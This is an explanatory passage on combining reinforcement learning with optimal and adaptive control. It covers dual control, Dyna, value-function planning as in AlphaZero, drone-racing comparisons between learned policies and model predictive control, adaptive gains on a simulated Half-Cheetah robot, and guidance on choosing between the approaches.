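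Both fields also need informative data. Just as data from the half-distance policy fitted three different formulas for the cart's cost, it fits all of these models of the dynamics:

x′ = x + u

x′ = 1.5x + 2u

x′ = 0.5x

A planner that uses the third model will stop pushing, because the model predicts the cart will come to rest by itself. To tell the models apart, the pushes have to vary in a way that the position doesn't determine. Engineers call data with enough variation *persistently exciting*. Random exploration, as in an ε-greedy learner, is one way to produce such data.

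But a disturbance that helps identification makes regulation worse. Many adaptive controllers avoid this conflict because they can track a reference without identifying the whole system. The direct method for the weak motor, for example, needs only the right k. According to Vernade and colleagues, some exploration strategies in reinforcement learning are similarly designed to collect only the data needed to find a good policy.

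#### Dual control

In control theory this conflict is called *dual control*, a term the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced in the early 1960s. Each action both moves the system and reveals how it responds. In principle, one can find the best compromise by adding the controller's beliefs about the system to the state and solving the Bellman equation for this larger state.

In the example of the cart whose motor may be wired backwards, a controller that plans with the motor's average strength, which is zero, never pushes and so never learns which way the motor is wired. A dual controller, which takes its beliefs about the wiring into account when it plans, would make a tiny test push. The teacher, which already knew the wiring, never demonstrated that push. The dual controller's total cost from x = 1 is 2.62, of which 1 comes from the step used for the test.

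Another approach is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which researchers in control and statistics discovered independently. The learner acts as if the most favourable plausible model were true. Here it assumes one direction and immediately pushes 0.618. Its total cost is 1.62 if it guessed right and 5.62 if it guessed wrong, or 3.62 on average. That is worse than the test push in this example, but optimism is much easier to compute, and its regret has proven limits for some kinds of problem.

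Exact dual control is rarely practical. A linear system with 12 state variables and 6 actions has 216 unknown coefficients. Even if a normal distribution describes the uncertainty about them, it may need 216 means and more than 23,000 variances and covariances, all of which become part of the state.

#### Stored experience and hidden states

Vernade and colleagues point out that a replay buffer can serve as a model. If it holds the transition "from 2, push −1, cost 5, arrive at 1", a program can look up the result of that push without repeating it. Q-learning on stored transitions then resembles planning, although Q-learning is classed as model-free. Unlike the model x′ = x + u, the buffer can't supply the result of a push that nobody has tried. But it also can't generate a wrong result, which may be why replay buffers sometimes match or beat learned models in complex environments.

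When sensors don't measure the whole state, control engineers usually estimate it, for example with a Kalman filter. Reinforcement learning researchers more often give the policy a summary of past observations, such as the last few camera images or the memory of a recurrent network. For instance, if a robot's sensors measure only how fast its joints turn, both approaches have to infer the joint angles from earlier readings.

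### Planning with what the learner has learned

*Dyna*, which Sutton proposed in 1990, combines direct and indirect learning. It applies a method such as Q-learning to real experience, uses the same experience to update a model, and then applies the method to imaginary experience from the model.

Suppose the cart starts at 4, and the learner always pushes it by −1 and estimates the total cost from each position. The four steps cost 17, 10, 5 and 2, so the total from 4 is 34. If all estimates start at zero, the estimate for 4 is only 17 after the first run, because the estimate for 3 was still zero when the learner used it. The next three runs raise it to 27, 32 and 34. A learner without a model therefore needs 16 real pushes. Dyna needs only four, because it can repeat the other three runs in its model.

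This works so well because the model is exact after one run. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how, when the model is inexact, the optimiser may favour actions that exploit the model's errors. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans using a model whose cost predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the lowest predicted cost will look about 3.2 units better than it is. A more thorough search makes this worse because it finds more extreme errors.

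#### Ending a plan with a learned value

Model predictive control needs a cost for the state where each short plan ends, and a learned value function can supply it. Bertsekas interprets the game program AlphaZero in these terms in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022). Before a match, AlphaZero trains a network to evaluate positions. During the match, it searches ahead from the current position and uses the network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. It plays much better with the search than with the network alone.

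Bertsekas explains the improvement with Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by repeated correction. Looking one step ahead with an approximate value function and then following the resulting policy amounts to one Newton step towards the solution of the Bellman equation. Close to the solution, each step roughly squares the error.

On the cart, suppose the learned cost-to-go is 3x² instead of 1.618x², so it is 85% too high. Looking one step ahead means minimising

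x² + u² + 3(x + u)²

which gives u = −0.75x. The true total cost of that policy is 1.667x², only 3% above the optimum. Looking two steps ahead reduces the excess to 0.06%. A mediocre value function can therefore produce a very good controller, provided that the model is right. AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game, while a robot's planner usually doesn't have exact dynamics.

TD-MPC2, a popular method for simulated robots, learns both the model and the value function. Its planner chooses the actions the learner takes, but its critic has to evaluate the policy's actions, so the critic may have little data on what the policy would do. Three extensions of TD-MPC2 restrain the policy to reduce this mismatch. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a newer method, MRS.Q, with TD-MPC2 and these extensions on more than 50 control tasks. After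 a million training steps per task, MRS.Q performed significantly better than all four.

Learning can also improve a planner that starts with an engineer's model. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) uses data from a drone's earlier laps to improve the next ones. In the usual form of this method, each plan must end in a state that the drone reached on an earlier lap, and the cost of the rest of that lap serves as the plan's terminal cost. Over successive laps, the drone's path tightens around the gates and its lap time falls.

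Another combination puts the planner inside the policy. The *Drone Racing* page of the University of Zurich's Robotics and Perception Group describes a 2024 actor-critic method whose actor contains a differentiable model predictive controller. The method raced drones at up to 21 metres per second and matched the best model-free learning. The group also found a relationship between the critic's values and the planner's cost function.

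### Did the racing drone win through a better optimiser?

In drone racing, a small aircraft with four rotors has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two controllers that use model predictive control:

- *Trajectory tracking* follows the fastest possible flight through the gates, which a program calculates beforehand from a model. The calculation takes hours.
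- *Contouring control* follows a path but chooses its own timing. It trades progress along the path against distance from it.

The learned policy was not given a path to follow. Its reward at each step was the reduction in the drone's distance to the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating quickly. It also lost 10 points for a crash and gained 10 for finishing. Without a discount, the distance terms would add up to nearly the same total however slowly the drone flew, because the intermediate distances cancel. The discount makes early progress worth more, so it rewards speed.

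All three methods used the same simple model for planning or training. During the policy's training, Song and colleagues also varied properties such as drag and thrust, a technique called *domain randomisation*. They then tested every method from 50 starting positions in simulation, and on a real drone. The entries are average lap times and success rates:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
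|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The engineered controllers were faster on the model they were designed for, but they left almost no margin for error. At full thrust, a drone that drifts off its planned trajectory has no spare power to get back. Engineers had previously made both controllers reliable on real drones by slowing them to laps of 6.12 and 5.8 seconds.

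To find out why the learned policy was more robust, Song and colleagues trained another policy with the cost function from trajectory tracking. If reinforcement learning were the better optimiser, this policy should have tracked the trajectory more closely than model predictive control did. It tracked it less closely. They then compared policies trained with the two objectives, this time without domain randomisation:

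| Objective | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Track the fastest trajectory | Smaller tracking error, fails on the realistic model | Larger tracking error, fails on the realistic model |
| Make progress towards the next gate | Not tested | Passes every gate on both models |

Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning won because it optimised a better objective, not because it was a better optimiser. The bottom row supports this, and domain randomisation can't explain it. But they left the cell for optimal control with the gate objective empty, because that objective changes abruptly at each gate and isn't convex, so the usual solvers can't handle it. Reinforcement learning can, which is an advantage as an optimiser even if it does worse on objectives that suit those solvers.

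On a more powerful drone, a learned policy that had trained for ten minutes in simulation beat three professional pilots, including a former world champion. It had help from a motion capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly, and it reacted with less delay than a person.

#### Later races

Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, came close to filling the empty cell. They used *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which doesn't need slopes. At each step it tries 8,192 random variations of its current plan in the model and averages them with weights proportional to

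e^(−J/λ)

where J is a plan's cost and λ sets how strongly the average favours the cheapest plans. MPPI learns only from scores, like a model-free learner, but it gets them from a model without flying the plans.

Their gate objective adds up reductions in the squared distance to the next gate over a horizon of 0.6 seconds. They also added a penalty to keep the drone near each gate as it passes. The table gives total flight times in seconds, for three laps in each simulated test:

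| Track | Contouring, usual solver | Contouring, MPPI | Gate progress, MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, simulated | 7.65 | 7.14 | 7.47 |
| Figure-8, simulated | 12.03 | 10.26 | 11.16 |
| Split-S, simulated | 17.10 | 17.43 | 17.16 |
| Small circle, real | 5.84 | 7.13 | 6.56 |

With the same MPPI solver, the gate objective was slower than contouring on two simulated tracks and faster in the other two tests. The fastest real flight used the older objective with the usual solver. These results show that a planner can use the gate objective, but not that the objective makes a planner faster. They also don't settle the question about robustness, because Zhao and colleagues didn't include a learned policy or report success rates under model errors.

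In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) improved contouring control instead. They surrounded the path with a tunnel that narrows at each gate, and fitted a correction to the model using real flight data. They also tuned the controller's eight parameters by Bayesian optimisation over 600 simulated episodes. With the same track and type of drone as the 2023 study, the new controller averaged 5.38 seconds and succeeded every time. In that earlier study, the learned policy averaged 5.35 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time.

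So planning a path first doesn't have to make optimal control fragile. But Krinner and colleagues' tuning does support the original point about objectives, because it scored each set of parameters by lap time, plus a penalty when the solver failed. The planner still optimised a substitute objective, but the tuning selected that objective using results on the task itself.

The controller took more engineering than a learned policy, including special handling of delays and solver failures. Its safety proof assumes hard limits, but the version that flew used penalties instead to keep the solver reliable. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the controller's perfect record, which was measured over ten runs of three laps.

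#### Fairer baselines

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) suspected that many comparisons favour reinforcement learning by accident. Researchers train the learned policy on the test task with a precise objective, but often compare it with a conventional controller hand-tuned for hovering. The policy may also receive the upcoming trajectory when the conventional controller doesn't.

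Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences in a simulated tracking task. The conventional controller was a *geometric controller*, a fixed formula with eight adjustable gains, which a program tuned on the same objective as the policy. On an ordinary drone, the policy averaged a reward of 14.2 out of a maximum of 15, and the geometric controller averaged 13.4. On a drone with an arm attached, the policy averaged 13.6 and the geometric controller 13.8. The researchers conclude that the geometric controller does better on reward, but it did so only on the drone with the arm, and by only 0.2.

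The geometric controller's error shrank to zero, while the policy kept a small error but recovered faster from a large disturbance. With 1.5 seconds' notice to catch a thrown ball, the policy caught every ball and the geometric controller caught about half. With two seconds' notice, both caught nearly all of them.

The policy depended much more on its simulator than the geometric controller did. When Kunapuli and colleagues trained both without realistic motors and then tested them with realistic motors, the policy's average reward was 2.9 and the geometric controller's was 12.7. Training with realistic motors raised the policy's average reward to 13.1.

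### A robot whose joints change

Vernade and colleagues combined reinforcement learning and optimal control on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic for a million steps. It learned to run after about 200,000 steps and improved little after that. They then fixed the policy, ran it for another 200,000 steps, and halved the damping in all six joints, as oiling them might. The robot's performance fell drastically because the policy was still choosing torques suited to the original damping.

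The gait itself was still suitable, so Vernade and colleagues trained a policy that chose a target angle r for each joint. A simple low-level controller then turned the target into a torque:

torque = k₁r + k₂θ + k₃θ̇

Here θ is the joint's angle and θ̇ is its speed. With fixed gains, this performed as well as the original policy at first, but only slightly better after the damping changed.

The solution was to let the low-level controller adapt. In *model-reference adaptive control*, the designer specifies a reference model of how the system should respond, and the controller adjusts its gains until the real system responds the same way. The direct method for the cart's weak motor used "halve the distance" as its reference model. For the Half-Cheetah, Vernade and colleagues fitted the reference model to 200,000 steps of running with the original joints.

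One can see which gain has to change by treating each joint as a damped spring. In suitable units, the torque changes the joint's motion to

θ̈ + (D − k₃)θ̇ + (S − k₂)θ = k₁r

where D is the damping and S the stiffness. If D falls by half, setting k₃ to −D/2 restores the original equation. The controller doesn't calculate this value, but changes k₃ gradually to reduce its prediction errors. With this adaptation, the robot ran well again without any further training of the policy.

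The standard method's stability proof uses a Lyapunov function that adds the squared tracking error to the squared errors in the gains, and engineers choose the updates so that this sum falls. The proof requires that some setting of the gains would reproduce the reference model exactly. A running robot can't meet this requirement, because no linear reference model can reproduce the impacts of its feet on the ground.

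Errors measured against a separate reference path soon became too large to be useful, so Vernade and colleagues restarted the reference model from the robot's actual state at every step and used only the error in the next prediction. They concede that this change gives up the theoretical guarantees. They also needed a very small step size and a limit on the gain to keep the adaptation stable.

The experiment gave the adaptive controller one advantage, because its designers knew that only the damping would change and let the controller adjust only k₃. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of training the policy further, which might be slower but could discover a faster gait for the looser joints. The adaptive controller can only restore the old motion, much as the cart with the weak motor could go back to halving the distance without reaching the lowest cost.

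### Choosing an approach

If a reasonable model exists, it usually makes sense to try model-based control first. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) presents a test for when reinforcement learning might do better. It first compares an ordinary model predictive controller with a hypothetical one that is given every disturbance in advance. If that information would barely reduce the cost, a learner has little to gain. Otherwise, the test checks whether the model's errors depend on the state and action, because a learner can't predict errors that are pure noise.

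Schulte and colleagues then trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on five simulated problems to check the results. The saving is the average reduction in cost from perfect knowledge:

| Problem | What the model leaves out | Saving | Predictable errors? | Cost, model predictive control | Cost, better learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Noise in velocity | 11% | Not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
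| Pole on a cart | Noise in all variables | 88% | No | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Pole on a cart | Friction and an uneven track | 98% | Yes | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Chemical reactor | Correct reaction rates | 0.3% | Not needed | 1,332 | 1,346 |
| Drone near the ground | Airflow from the ground | 4% | Not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

Reinforcement learning outperformed optimal control only on the uneven track, where the force missing from the model followed a pattern. The reactor's model was also wrong, but the process was slow enough for feedback to correct the errors. Five simulated problems are a small sample, and even the track result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was necessary, because an engineer could also fit the missing force from data and add it to the model, as Krinner and colleagues did for the drone.

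When no good model exists, the choice between reinforcement learning and optimal control may depend on how many trials are practical. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their policy on 200 million simulated steps in about half an hour. At 50 steps per second, a single real drone would need about 46 days of continuous flight to collect as many. Model-free learning is therefore attractive mainly when a fast, realistic simulator is available. On real hardware, learning a model or tuning a few gains by Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials.

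Model predictive control usually handles constraints better than a learned policy does, especially if the constraints change. A new speed limit can be added directly to the planner, while a policy may need more training and still isn't guaranteed to obey the limit. One compromise is a *safety filter*, which allows the policy's action unless it would make the limits impossible to keep. The filter needs a model accurate enough to predict this.

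The controller also has to act in time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* points out that a planner must finish its calculation before each deadline, while running a trained policy only requires evaluating a network. In Zhao and colleagues' real flights, the onboard computer was too slow for 8,192 plans per step, so they used 2,048. They attribute MPPI's slower contouring flights to this reduction.

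When a good reference trajectory is already available, the problem is tracking it, and a well-tuned conventional or adaptive controller is hard to outperform. Reinforcement learning has more to offer when finding the trajectory is the hard part, as in running or racing. Even then, it can build on the existing controller. In *residual* reinforcement learning, the policy learns only a correction to that controller's actions, so training starts from behaviour that already works.
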